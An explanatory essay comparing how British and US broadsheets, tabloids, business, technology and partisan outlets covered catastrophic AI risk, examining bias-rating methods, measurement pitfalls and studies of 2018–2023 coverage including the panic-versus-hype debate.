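# How elite, tabloid, trade and partisan news outlets differ in covering catastrophic AI risk

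## Kinds of news outlet and what is compared

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or mass death. News outlets differ in how often they mention it, how alarmed they sound, and what they consider the danger to be. Researchers have compared British broadsheets with tabloids, quality papers with business and technology titles, and left-leaning with right-leaning outlets in the United States. The American comparisons are also relevant to whether left-leaning and right-leaning outlets moved apart on the subject after 2023.

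OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the "pause letter", which asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it.

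### Kinds of outlet

An elite outlet is a national quality newspaper, magazine or broadcaster with an audience of decision-makers, such as the New York Times, The Economist or the BBC. Britain's elite newspapers, such as the Guardian, the Times and the Daily Telegraph, are called broadsheets after the large pages they all once had. A tabloid is a popular newspaper or site that favours short, dramatic stories, such as the Sun and the Daily Mirror in Britain or the New York Post in the United States. "Tabloid" was originally a page size too, but several broadsheets have since shrunk to it, so the word is more useful as a description of style.

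The trade press serves people who work in an industry or follow it closely. Here the industry is technology, and the titles include Wired, TechCrunch and The Register. Business media, such as Forbes, Fortune and the television channel CNBC, cover companies and markets. A partisan outlet is one that a named rating body places on the political left or right. For example, the US company AllSides rates Newsmax and One America News as Right and the Guardian as Left in its *Media Bias* list.

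An outlet can belong to more than one kind, as the Guardian's label suggests. The New York Post is a tabloid, and AllSides rates its news Right. The Wall Street Journal is both an elite and a business title. *Wall Street Journal Bias and Reliability*, a profile by Ad Fontes Media, another US rating firm, describes it as a business-focused daily with 37 Pulitzer Prizes.

British newspapers show the overlap most clearly. A table in the public-health study *Newspaper coverage of food insecurity in UK, 2016–2019* lists the political stance and market class of nine national titles, counting Sunday editions with their dailies.

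| Market class | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Guardian | Independent | Times, Telegraph |
| Mid-market | | | Daily Mail, Daily Express |
| Popular | Daily Mirror | Daily Star | Sun |

A paper's style doesn't determine its politics, but most of Britain's big popular and mid-market papers are on the right. Press Gazette, a trade title for British journalists, wrote in 2024 that only the Guardian and the Mirror were broadly left-wing in their coverage. Their combined circulation was 300,000, compared with about 1.8 million for the Mail, Express, Sun and Telegraph titles. So if a study finds that tabloids were more alarmed about AI than broadsheets, some of the difference might be political, depending on which tabloids it sampled.

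The Daily Mail is hard to classify as either tabloid or partisan. In a YouGov poll from around 2016, 81% of Britons with an opinion on the paper's politics considered it right-wing, though 39% to 49% of respondents had no opinion on each paper in the poll. AllSides (2025) moved the Mail from Right to Lean Right after a review in which the whole panel agreed that its defining bias was sensationalism. Reviewers on the right thought the sensationalism was mostly a matter of style, while those on the left thought it more often served the right. A study that compares word counts is unlikely to separate the paper's tabloid style from its politics when trained reviewers can't agree on how to do so.

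### Leaning ratings

A leaning rating labels a whole outlet's political position. The two rating bodies that matter most here measure somewhat different things.

AllSides tries to measure how Americans of different politics perceive an outlet. In its editorial reviews, a panel of six to nine people from the left, centre and right reads an outlet's recent output, and each panellist scores it from −6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right). In its blind surveys, ordinary Americans rate headlines and articles with the branding removed. In both methods, AllSides averages the scores within each political group before averaging across the groups, so a surplus of left-wing raters does not skew the result. The final score places the outlet in one of five categories: Left, Lean Left, Center (−0.99 to +0.99), Lean Right and Right. A review keeps its full weight for seven months, but only 55% of it by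 fifteen months and 10% by two years.

Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* describes something closer to a marking scheme. A reviewer reads at least ten headlines and five full stories and scores the outlet from −10 to +10 in four categories, which combine like this:

score = 0.35 × economic position + 0.35 × social position + 0.15 × balance of news reporting + 0.15 × editorial bias

In the site's example, an outlet rated −2.5 for economics, −7.5 for social values, −5 for news and 0 for editorials scores about −4.25 overall, within the Left-Center band (−2.0 to −4.9). A primary editor makes the final decision. The site scores factual reliability separately. It concedes that there is no accepted scientific formula for political bias and that its scale mainly fits American politics.

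Economic and social ideology make up 70% of the score, and the balance of straight news reporting only 15%. A hypothetical outlet with perfectly balanced news (0) and +7.5 in each of the other categories would score about +6.4 and be labelled Right. A researcher who relied on that label would classify all its balanced news stories as Right too. These weights apply to reviews from January 2025 onwards, so many labels in studies of earlier coverage come from an older version of the method.

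Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* counts 9,850 live sources, while AllSides has rated a little over 2,400, so Media Bias/Fact Check is more useful for a study of many websites. AllSides typically rates online text, not television or radio, so its label for a broadcaster's website is weak evidence about what the channel broadcasts.

An outlet's rating sometimes depends on the rating method. In August 2025, 543 people rated the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages blind, and their average was Lean Left. Three months later a panel rated the pages Lean Right, and AllSides kept its Lean Right rating. Its explanation is that readers further to the right may see establishment conservatism as centrist or even mildly left-wing. That is reasonable, but it also implies that a single left–right scale leaves out a good deal.

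#### What one label hides

A single rating for the Journal also hides the difference between its news and its opinion pieces. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Wall Street Journal* rates the whole paper Right-Center, with a score of 4.2, because it combines news that has little bias with a strongly right-wing editorial stance. Few of the paper's articles would match that average. In Ad Fontes Media's *Fact or Opinion?*, which plots 375 separate ratings of Journal items, the news reports are generally near the middle and the opinion pieces further out. AllSides rates news and opinion separately, and rates the Journal's news Center. If the paper ran a neutral report on the extinction statement and then a column mocking the statement, both would count as Right-Center coverage of catastrophic AI risk under a single label.

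A score of 4.2 is also only 0.8 below the Right band, so a modest increase by the reviewer would move all those articles into another group. Julie Mastrine of AllSides acknowledged this problem with her company's categories to Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, and called the five-point scale "inherently limited".

Another problem is that news agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters supply stories to many other outlets, which print them with few or no changes. If a right-leaning site runs an Associated Press story about AI and extinction, a study that classifies stories by the site's label counts it as right-leaning coverage, even though AllSides rates the Associated Press Lean Left. If thirty sites run the story, the study counts it thirty times. I expect agency stories to make left-leaning and right-leaning outlets look more alike than they would if a study counted only their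 own reporting.

Outlets that share a political label can be very different kinds of publication. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gave each of 69 US websites a single rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. By their article counts, three business titles (Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business) supply roughly nine in ten of the Right-Center group's articles. The Left-Center group includes the New York Times and the Washington Post, but also Business Insider, CNBC and Wired. The largest contributor to the Left group is Mashable, a site about technology and internet culture, whereas political sites such as Hot Air and NewsBusters dominate the Right group. A gap between any two of these groups could therefore come from politics or from the difference between a business magazine and a general newspaper, and the labels alone don't show which.

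### Volume, share, tone and frame

Saying that one outlet covers AI extinction more than another can mean at least two things. The first outlet may have a higher volume of coverage, which is the number of items or minutes of airtime that mention catastrophic AI risk, or a higher share, which is volume divided by a stated total.

If outlet A ran 100 extinction stories among 2,000 about AI, and outlet B ran 20 among 200, A would lead by five to one on volume, but B would lead by two to one on share, with 10% against A's 5%. Volume is the better guide to how much material on the subject is in circulation, while share better shows how prominent the subject is within an outlet's AI coverage and allows a fairer comparison between large and small newsrooms.

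The comparison also depends on which total is used to calculate the shares. Suppose that 500 of A's AI stories and 160 of B's report some harm from AI, and that these include all the extinction stories. Extinction stories then make up 20% of A's harm stories and 12.5% of B's, so the order reverses again even though the articles are the same. Allaham and colleagues, for example, calculated their shares only from articles that report at least one negative impact of AI.

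Tone is how positive or negative an item's language is. Software usually scores it, in the simplest case by counting words from lists of positive and negative terms. A negative score doesn't show what the article is negative about, so stories unrelated to human extinction can get one. A story about lay-offs at a call centre will score as negative. So will a story about biased software, such as the one Allaham and colleagues found in left-leaning outlets about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition tool matched her to a carjacking suspect. A calm interview with a scientist who expects AI to kill everyone, however, may score as neutral. Negative tone towards AI is therefore poor evidence of fear of catastrophe unless researchers have first picked out the articles about catastrophe.

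A frame is a news item's account of what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done about it. Carroll (2025), in *Media Bias Alert*, collected headlines about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. CNN's report opened with the government acting to "monitor and regulate the risks" of the technology. Fox News warned in a headline that the order could "centralize control over tech". CNN presented AI as the source of the risk and the government as providing the remedy, while Fox presented the government as the source of the risk. Carroll, a public-policy student, chose a handful of examples to make a point, so they don't establish how often either outlet used these frames.

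Outlets can frame AI risk differently even when the volume and tone of their coverage match. Suppose two outlets each run fifty gloomy articles about AI and extinction. One blames companies for racing each other and calls for regulation. The other blames the same companies for spreading a scare story that will get them favourable regulation. Their readers would come away with nearly opposite beliefs.

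### Divergence

A gap is a difference between two groups of outlets at one moment. Divergence is how much that gap grows over time, measured as the later gap minus the earlier one.

In another invented example, catastrophic risk appears in 4% of left-leaning outlets' AI stories and 3% of right-leaning outlets' AI stories in 2022, a gap of 1 percentage point. In 2024 the figures are 10% and 5%, a gap of 5 points.

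divergence = (10 − 5) − (4 − 3) = 4 percentage points

Both sides increased their coverage in this example and they diverged anyway. Had the left been 5 points ahead in both years, there would have been a large gap and no divergence at all. (If the two sides swap places, the subtraction can give a big number although they are no further apart than before. That is better described as a reversal.)

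A study that pools several years into one figure can't show divergence, because it doesn't separate the earlier gap from the later one. With equal numbers of articles in each year, the example above pools to 7% for the left and 4% for the right. The pooled figures would be the same if the shares had been 7% and 4% in both years, or if the groups had started 5 points apart and finished 1 point apart. Allaham and colleagues pooled articles from January 2022 to October 2024, which includes the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement, so their data can show a gap between left and right but not when it appeared.

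Pooling years can create a gap between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that doesn't exist in any single year. Suppose both groups mention catastrophic risk in 2% of their AI stories in one year and 10% in the next. The left-leaning group publishes 100 AI stories in the first year and 900 in the second, while the right-leaning group publishes 500 in each. Over both years, the share is 9.2% for the left-leaning group and 6% for the right-leaning group. The 3.2-point gap arises only because the left-leaning group published most of its stories in the second year, when both groups mentioned the risk more often.

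Separate figures for each year solve these problems, but only if the outlets in each group stay the same. AllSides (2026) moved The Bulwark, a political site, from Lean Right to Left after a panel reviewed it in December 2025. A researcher who used the old label for earlier articles and the new one for later articles could mistake this change for a widening gap between left and right coverage.

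## British broadsheets and tabloids, 2018 and 2023

Researchers at Oxford measured how the British press covered AI in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and people still quote their figures when arguing about whether newspapers exaggerate the dangers of AI. Later British studies focus on the first half of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared.

### Before ChatGPT

In December 2018, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published *An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen. The factsheet analysed 760 articles about AI that six mainstream British outlets had published in the first eight months of that year.

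Nearly 60% of the stories were prompted by a new product, announcement or initiative from industry. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, lists running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation among the products. Industry supplied 33% of the different sources in the articles, almost twice as many as universities and six times as many as government.

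Brennen and Nielsen concluded that the outlets often amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI's value. They also thought the coverage played down what governments might do about AI by treating it mainly as a private commercial matter.

Left-leaning outlets gave more attention to ethics and discrimination, while right-leaning outlets gave more to economics and geopolitics. This difference in framing has little to do with catastrophic AI risk, but it is a useful baseline because it shows that the two sides already had different worries before most readers had heard of language models.

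*What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a later paper by the same team, examines how the news builds up expectations of AI. It uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts are worded and whose interests the wording serves. The team noted that journalists chose particular sources to describe the future and explained AI by comparing it with other things. The team argues that these choices led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical system that could do almost anything a person can, and the pseudo version is a collection of separate technologies that together could solve nearly any problem.

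British newspapers were already often discussing machines with human-like breadth in 2018, mostly as a promise. Arguments that AI could overpower humanity also start from machines with very broad abilities. But a reader who took the 2018 coverage at face value would have had an inflated idea of what AI could do and no particular reason to fear it.

### Headlines in early 2023

In *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, Roe and Perkins (2023) searched the Lexis newspaper database for British headlines containing a term such as "ChatGPT", "AI" or "Bard" (Google's chatbot at the time). They kept 671 headlines from 1 January to 30 May 2023. The monthly total rose from 38 in January to 195 in May.

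Titles with fewer than 20 headlines went into an "Other" category, leaving six papers: the Times, the Telegraph, the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star. "Other" included the Sun as well as regional papers like the Liverpool Echo, so only the Mail and the Star represent the tabloids in the comparison, with only 73 headlines between them.

Roe and Perkins drew their themes from the headlines themselves, not from a fixed list. "Impending danger" covers strongly worded warnings of imminent damage or disruption to society. "Explanation" covers headlines about what a product is or does. Two more themes cover AI's positive capabilities and its negative ones, such as errors and criminal uses. Small numbers of headlines were jokes, described a journalist's experiment with a chatbot, or did not fit any theme.

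| Title | Headlines | Impending danger | Explanation | Negative capabilities | Positive capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times | 109 | 47% | 19% | 0% | 15% |
| Telegraph | 132 | 34% | 26% | 11% | 14% |
| Guardian | 97 | 32% | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| Independent | 166 | 33% | 33% | 19% | 9% |
| Daily Mail | 31 | 29% | 32% | 23% | 16% |
| Daily Star | 42 | 50% | 10% | 12% | 19% |
| Other | 92 | 40% | 15% | 5% | 23% |
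| All | 671 | 37% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

(Roe and Perkins's own tables disagree by a headline or two on the totals for the Mail and the Independent, which is why the column doesn't add up exactly.)

The 37% of headlines in the danger theme include some about harms other than AI killing people. Roe and Perkins give three examples of the theme. The Mail's headline is about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. The Telegraph's reports that the head of OpenAI had warned US senators of "significant harm" and a risk of catastrophe. Only the Independent's, which mentions Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", clearly refers to extinction. Roe and Perkins don't say how many of the 248 danger headlines resemble the Mail's and how many resemble the Independent's. The share about catastrophic AI risk must be lower than 37%, perhaps much lower.

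The 13% figure for positive headlines has also been widely quoted, but not all of the other 87% were negative. Headlines about danger, errors or misuse made up 48% of the total, and the remaining 38% or so were neither positive nor negative. Roe and Perkins also give the positive share as 11% at one point, though 89 of 671 headlines is 13%.

#### Broadsheets against tabloids

The four broadsheets together used danger headlines 36% of the time, and the two tabloids 41%. This difference is at most weak evidence that tabloids are more alarmist, because the two groups would have been level if Roe and Perkins had put four of the tabloids' 30 danger headlines into another category.

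The two tabloids also differ widely. Of the six papers, the Star has the highest share of headlines warning of danger and the Mail has the lowest. The Times comes second, well ahead of the other broadsheets. Knowing that a paper is a tabloid therefore doesn't help much in predicting this share.

The Times's 47% for "impending danger" may partly reflect how Roe and Perkins sorted its headlines. Their table lists no Times headlines about AI's negative capabilities, yet one of their three examples of that theme is a Times headline about a chatbot that failed a French philosophy exam. If other Times headlines of that kind were counted under "impending danger", the 47% is too high. Similarly, the table lists no "experiment" headlines in The Independent, yet an example of that theme comes from that paper. These may be isolated errors, but the comparison depends on so few headlines that even isolated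 errors can affect it.

The tabloid comparison is also limited because it counts how often warnings appeared but not how lurid they were, so a sensational tabloid headline about danger counts the same as a restrained broadsheet one.

#### Left against right

Roe and Perkins classified each paper's politics using a YouGov survey of readers. Their labels match those in the earlier table of British papers, with the Guardian alone on the left. They label the Star centrist, but in one passage call it traditionally left-leaning. They found few significant differences between left-leaning and right-leaning papers, and no strong evidence of the polarisation that Brennen and Nielsen had described.

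The numbers mostly support them. Danger headlines make up 39% of the total in the three right-wing papers combined and 32% in the Guardian, a gap of about 7 points. But the Times and the Telegraph, both right-wing broadsheets, are 13 points apart. Because the Guardian is the only left-wing paper in the comparison, a habit particular to it could be mistaken for one shared by the left-wing press.

Roe and Perkins suggest two tendencies, but their table supports neither very well. They write that the Telegraph and the Times had a higher proportion of both danger and explanation headlines, but the Guardian has the highest share of explanation headlines of any paper. They also connect the Guardian's headlines on AI's negative capabilities with an interest in ethics, but such headlines make up 14% of the Guardian's total and 23% of the Mail's.

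The 2018 and 2023 studies do not show whether left and right moved closer together, because they measured different things. Brennen and Nielsen recorded what articles were about, while Roe and Perkins recorded mainly whether headlines were worried, neutral or pleased. Roe and Perkins would count both a left-wing headline warning of mass discrimination and a right-wing one warning of Chinese AI weapons as impending danger. The contrast found in 2018 could therefore have persisted, or even grown, without appearing in the 2023 figures. Roe and Perkins also note that they had a smaller sample and a shorter period.

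Their sample ended on 30 May 2023, the day the extinction statement came out, so it could include stories published online that day but not the next morning's papers or anything from June. The pause letter falls well inside the period, but they didn't break the themes down by month, so we can't tell from their figures whether danger headlines became more common after the letter.

### Searching for "existential risk"

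A study of headlines misses articles that mention extinction only in the body. Nerlich (2023), in the University of Nottingham blog post *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched full articles in the Nexis database for "existential risk" together with AI. The search, run on 8 June 2023, nine days after the extinction statement, returned more than 2,000 English-language articles going back to 2005 and about 200 from British newspapers, the earliest from 2007.

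Nerlich gives no counts by newspaper, but she quotes many of the British articles, and nearly all the papers she quotes are broadsheets. Her first example is a 2007 Telegraph piece about a television series on the future. In 2014 the Independent ran an article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who said that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be a historic mistake. In 2016 the Guardian interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever cleverer machines. Nerlich mentions tabloids only in passing, noting that some nicknamed a Cambridge research centre on existential risk the centre for "Terminator studies".

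She picked examples to trace the debate over time, not to represent each kind of paper. The phrase "existential risk" probably matters too, because it is an academic term and a tabloid is more likely to write that robots could wipe us out. A search for that term would find the broadsheets' articles about extinction but miss many of the tabloids'.

Horváthová's (2025) *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, used a much wider list of search terms, pairing AI with words that included "extinction", "doomsday", "apocalypse", "rogue" and "superintelligence". The search ran from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023 and found 423 articles. After she removed accidental matches, 196 articles from 33 newspapers remained. Her search produced about as many British articles for six months as Nerlich's did for sixteen years.

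The Daily Mail ran the most articles with the wider vocabulary, 32, followed by the Independent with 31 and the Guardian with 30. The Times had 19, the Telegraph 14, the Financial Times 12, the Sun 9 and the Star 5. The Daily Mirror, the Daily Express and the free paper Metro had one each.

The quality papers published more than twice as many articles as the tabloids. The Times, the Telegraph, the Guardian, the Independent and the Financial Times published 106 of the 196 articles, while the Mail, the Sun, the Star, the Mirror, the Express and Metro published 49. The Mail alone published about two-thirds of those 49, so the other tabloids contributed very little.

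Popular and right-leaning papers overlap heavily in this sample. The right-leaning Mail, Sun and Express published 42 of the 49 tabloid and mid-market articles, while the left-leaning Mirror published only one. The same overlap appears in larger samples outside Britain.

Among the quality papers, the balance between left- and right-leaning coverage depends on how the Independent is classified. Horváthová classifies it as left-wing, while Roe and Perkins put it in the centre. On Horváthová's label, the left-leaning Guardian and Independent published 61 articles, against 33 for the right-leaning Times and Telegraph. If the Independent counts as centrist, the left-leaning total falls to the Guardian's 30, close to the right's 33.

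These counts measure volume, and calculating shares would require the total number of AI articles in each paper. Roe and Perkins's headline totals cover almost the same months, but the Mail's figures show that they can't serve as those totals. Horváthová found 32 Mail articles that mentioned existential risk, while Roe and Perkins found only 31 Mail headlines about AI of any kind, including none in January and two in February. For both figures to be complete, nearly every Mail story about AI would have had to mention existential risk. Either the headline search missed much of the Mail's AI coverage, or many of Horváthová's Mail articles had no AI term in the headline. In both cases, the Mail's 29% danger share is based on a small part of that coverage.

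Horváthová's totals for the smaller titles could easily be a few articles too low. She set the database to group similar articles, and where duplicates still appeared she kept the most recent. That stops an agency story from being counted many times, but it also credits the story to only one paper when several may have run it.

Most of her 196 articles also mentioned existential risk only in passing, and some mentioned it to reject it. An article in the sample could be a long feature about extinction, a column calling the idea silly, or a business story with one alarming sentence near the end.

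### How a tabloid and three broadsheets wrote about it

None of these researchers put a broadsheet's headline next to a tabloid's from the same day. The closest comparison is Horváthová's detailed reading of five articles from the spring of 2023, which includes a Daily Mail feature and pieces from the Independent, the Guardian and the Times. (The fifth is from a Scottish paper, the Herald.)

The Mail's feature is dated 29 March, shortly after the pause letter, and runs to about 2,000 words. Its headline is a question about whether AI could destroy humanity, and the writer wonders whether we are creating a monster that will enslave us. Horváthová points to words such as "sinister", "monstrous" and "catastrophic". The writer calls a person who dealt with ChatGPT "an unwitting human". He ends by suggesting that developers abandon AI altogether, which goes well beyond the six-month pause proposed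 in the letter.

Much of the feature covers other subjects, including job losses, education, privacy and China's use of AI. The writer also complains that ChatGPT responded differently when asked for odes to Joe Biden and to Donald Trump, which he treats as a sign of left-wing bias. An article about extinction thus shows both the paper's tabloid style and its politics.

The Independent's 439-word news report on the extinction statement is much calmer in style than the Mail's article, but its headline, "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn", is arguably more alarming. The Mail's headline is a question, while the Independent's gives a conclusion and attributes it to experts. That conclusion also goes beyond the statement, whose signatories named nuclear war as a comparable priority but didn't claim that the risks were the same size.

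In the Guardian, the novelist Stephen Marche took the opposite view to the Mail. His column of 15 May discusses the same pause letter and dismisses talk of extinction as silly and a distraction. He argues that such talk works as advertising for technology companies, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. He sees the real dangers as problems like misinformation and economic inequality.

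The Times ran a piece by two Oxford professors, John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt, on six ways to contain AI. They took the danger seriously enough to discuss an international arms race, but also warned against over-regulation and argued that humans were still in control. Shadbolt had been making a similar case for years. Nerlich quotes him as saying in the Guardian in 2015 that even unintelligent programs could be an existential risk at a large enough scale, and she considers his a lone voice among the alarmed.

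These four articles are weak evidence for the political contrast of 2018, although they fit it well, with a critique of capitalism in the Guardian and a warning about regulation in the Times. Horváthová chose them to cover the range of themes in her sample, not to be typical of each paper. Two of the three broadsheet pieces are opinion articles by outside contributors. In 2023 the Guardian also published a feature on worst-case scenarios. Its headline quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, on how everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second. Choosing that feature instead of Marche's column would give a very different impression of the newspaper.

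#### Who the papers quoted

The five articles are most alike in their sources. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had recently left Google, appear repeatedly. The Mail cited Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as "tech world luminaries", along with Bill Gates. The Independent quoted Altman, Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI. Every source is a man from a rich Western country, and specialists from outside computing, industry and government hardly appear.

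Horváthová argues that the writers tended to quote an influential person on existential risk and then move on. They wrote little about how an AI might kill everyone, and only Marche seriously questioned the motives of the people giving the warning.

She says that her politics are left-wing and that she took up the subject because she had already noticed the press concentrating on what she calls distant apocalyptic futures. This is a reason to treat her interpretations with some caution, especially of articles she disagreed with. Her views matter less for the list of names, which anyone can check against the articles.

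### Panic or publicity?

Critics of the press cite these studies to argue both that newspapers spread panic about AI and that they repeat the industry's publicity, two complaints that at first seem incompatible.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies how the media cover technology, makes the first complaint. Mass media, Weiss-Blatt argues, play a key role in promoting "AI doomers", her term for people who expect AI to destroy humanity. She sets out the case at length in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Frightening stories attract readers, so editors favour them. Journalists then repeat warnings of extinction without explaining that many come from two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism, whose wealthy donors have paid for hundreds of organisations concerned with the risk. (Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better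 reasoning, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.)

Her statistical evidence on Britain is Roe and Perkins's 13%, which she uses to show that dystopian depictions of AI outweighed utopian ones. Danger headlines did outnumber positive ones by nearly three to one in their sample, but a headline about job losses is dystopian only in a loose sense. Horváthová does something similar when she cites the 37% as support for the finding that fears of an AI takeover had emerged.

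Weiss-Blatt's point about missing context has a little more support. People or institutions linked to effective altruism appear in all five articles that Horváthová read, but none of the articles mentions the movement. The sample is small and both researchers dislike the subject, but the observation is simply about whether a name appears.

The best-known reply is *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* by Nielsen, who worked on the 2018 factsheet. He accepts that some journalism follows the pattern Weiss-Blatt describes but thinks it is a small part of overall coverage. Besides the British figures from 2018, he cites Canadian research that found technology news generally optimistic, and a review of 30 studies from various countries that found mostly positive evaluations and an economic framing. He concludes that coverage tends to follow industry sources and often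 takes their claims at face value. The American site Nieman Lab republished the essay in May 2024 as *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine*.

Felix Simon, another Oxford researcher, had described AI news in 2023 as following a "hype cycle". According to SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the cycle starts when a new technology sets off wild expectations and promises.

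Nielsen relies mostly on studies that, as he acknowledges, predate the surge of interest in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. He also cites newer work by Roe and Perkins, and concedes that their results may be closer to Weiss-Blatt's concerns. His evidence is therefore strongest for the years before the dispute began, and Weiss-Blatt's for five months of headlines.

The two sides sometimes cite the same study for different claims. Roe and Perkins cite the 2018 study as evidence that British newspapers had concentrated on sensational existential threats instead of more urgent dangers. Nielsen, who helped to produce the study, says it shows that coverage was led by industry and often uncritical. The study's published summary fits his description much better, because it focuses on companies' claims about their products and doesn't mention existential threats.

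#### One story, counted two ways

Some of the disagreement disappears when the methods are applied to the same article. The Independent's headline about Musk, for example, reported that he would launch a chatbot called TruthGPT after warning of annihilation. Roe and Perkins counted the headline as impending danger. Brennen and Nielsen would presumably have counted the article as pegged to an industry product and sourced to an industry figure. Weiss-Blatt could reasonably add it to her evidence of panic, and Nielsen to his evidence of publicity.

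Musk was already both an industry source and a source of alarm by 2018. Horváthová notes that 12% of the articles in the 2018 study mentioned him, though some of those may have been about his other businesses. Newspapers had been quoting his description of AI as humanity's biggest existential threat since at least 2015. In Nerlich's history of the subject, the main early British voices are academics such as Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees. Musk joins them from 2015, and Altman and the other company heads are also prominent by 2023.

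The extinction statement is the clearest case. Company heads had signed it, so a reporter who passed it on without asking about their motives both let industry set the agenda and frightened readers. The Independent's report did roughly this. For articles about catastrophic AI risk, as opposed to AI in general, Weiss-Blatt and Nielsen make much the same criticism, that journalists don't examine their sources closely enough. But Weiss-Blatt worries that journalists overlook the interests of the donors and movements that fund the warnings, while Nielsen worries that they overlook those of the companies that sell the technology.

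The rest of the disagreement depends on what each side counts. A researcher who reads only headlines would count a product story with a frightening headline as panic, while one who reads the whole text and lists the sources would count it as publicity. A full-text search makes extinction look even more common, because it picks up articles that mention it only once. Nielsen is also describing everything that newspapers publish on AI, including articles about running shoes, while Weiss-Blatt is describing the stories that shaped the public argument in 2023. Warnings of catastrophe could be a small share of the first group and a large share of the second.

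A fairer test would apply both methods to the same articles from 2023 and report the results for each newspaper. It would record each article's headline, the event that prompted it, its sources and the share of its text about catastrophe. None of the British studies did this. I suspect it would show alarming headlines above fairly ordinary business stories, in broadsheets as well as tabloids.

Article counts also don't show how many people read each piece. In mid-2023 the Guardian's Steve Rose said that his worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as his best-case ones. The investor Ian Hogarth said that his Financial Times essay on the race to build "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's website the day it came out. Weiss-Blatt offers both as evidence that fear sells. Both examples come from the quality press, which suggests that the commercial temptation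 to alarm readers is not mainly a tabloid matter.

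## Quality, business and technology titles compared

Quality papers can differ from each other in how they cover AI as much as broadsheets differ from tabloids. The widest comparison scores headlines from ten newspapers in five countries on an index of "AI anxiety". Research on business and technology titles mostly covers their tone, topics and sources. Of these comparisons, only Horváthová's, with a British sample that included 12 Financial Times articles, counts articles on catastrophic AI risk for each title.

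### An index of AI anxiety

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, collected 1,682 headlines about AI from June 2022 to May 2023, six months either side of ChatGPT's release. They took the leading national and the leading regional paper from each of five countries:

| Country | National | Regional |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New York Times | San Francisco Chronicle |
| United Kingdom | Guardian | Manchester Evening News |
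| Spain | El País | La Voz de Galicia |
| France | Le Monde | Ouest France |
| Germany | Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung | Münchner Merkur |

They define AI anxiety as the uneasy feeling a text conveys when it presents AI as a sort of alien, opaque and independent of people. One example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that "we have just encountered an alien intelligence". They contrast anxiety with realism, which presents AI as something people build and are responsible for. A very hopeful headline can therefore also count as anxious.

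They looked for headline features that might convey this feeling. Software found the headlines in which AI performed the action and listed the verbs, which they then sorted by hand into human and non-human actions. Software also counted question marks, pronouns, and words about the future or uncertainty, and measured how easy each headline was to read. Names of people, places and organisations lowered the score, because they tie a story to something concrete. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, answered four yes-or-no questions about whether the headline presented AI as able to dehumanise us, escape our control, replace us, or do harm such as discrimination, killing or theft.

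After dropping five features that fitted poorly with the others, they combined the remaining nine by principal component analysis. This method replaces many overlapping measurements with a few weighted sums, called components, that capture most of the differences between headlines. A headline's score on a component is the sum of its nine standardised measurements, each multiplied by its weight on that component.

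anxiety index = component 1 + component 2 + component 3, rescaled to run from 0 to 10

The method finds features that vary together, but it can't show that they make anyone anxious. Sanguinetti and Palomo acknowledge that research on readers' perceptions is still needed. The nine features are also only loosely related. McDonald's omega, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.587, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

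The index is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The invented headline "Will AI take your job?" would gain points for its question mark, pronoun and lack of names, while another, "Geoffrey Hinton warns Toronto students that AI could end humanity", would lose points for naming a person and a city, even though it is about extinction. GPT-4o's four questions also feed into a single feature, so a headline about AI-assisted theft can count as much there as one about AI escaping human control.

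Peer reviewers asked why headlines alone were enough and how the team had checked GPT-4o's answers. Sanguinetti and Palomo replied that clickbait and human-like descriptions of AI are especially common in headlines. They had compared the model's answers with those of several sentiment-analysis tools and coded a headline by hand where the methods disagreed. This check would not catch a mistake that all the methods shared.

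#### Which papers scored high

The Manchester Evening News had the highest score, followed by the Guardian and the New York Times. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Le Monde and La Voz de Galicia had the lowest scores.

The papers' ranking for anxiety follows language more closely than market class. The top three all publish in English. The Manchester Evening News, the closest thing to a tabloid in the sample, ranks first, directly ahead of two of the world's best-known quality papers, while two others of similar standing are near the bottom. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that coverage was more sensational in Britain and America. Their machine translation of the non-English headlines may also have affected features such as pronouns and ease of reading.

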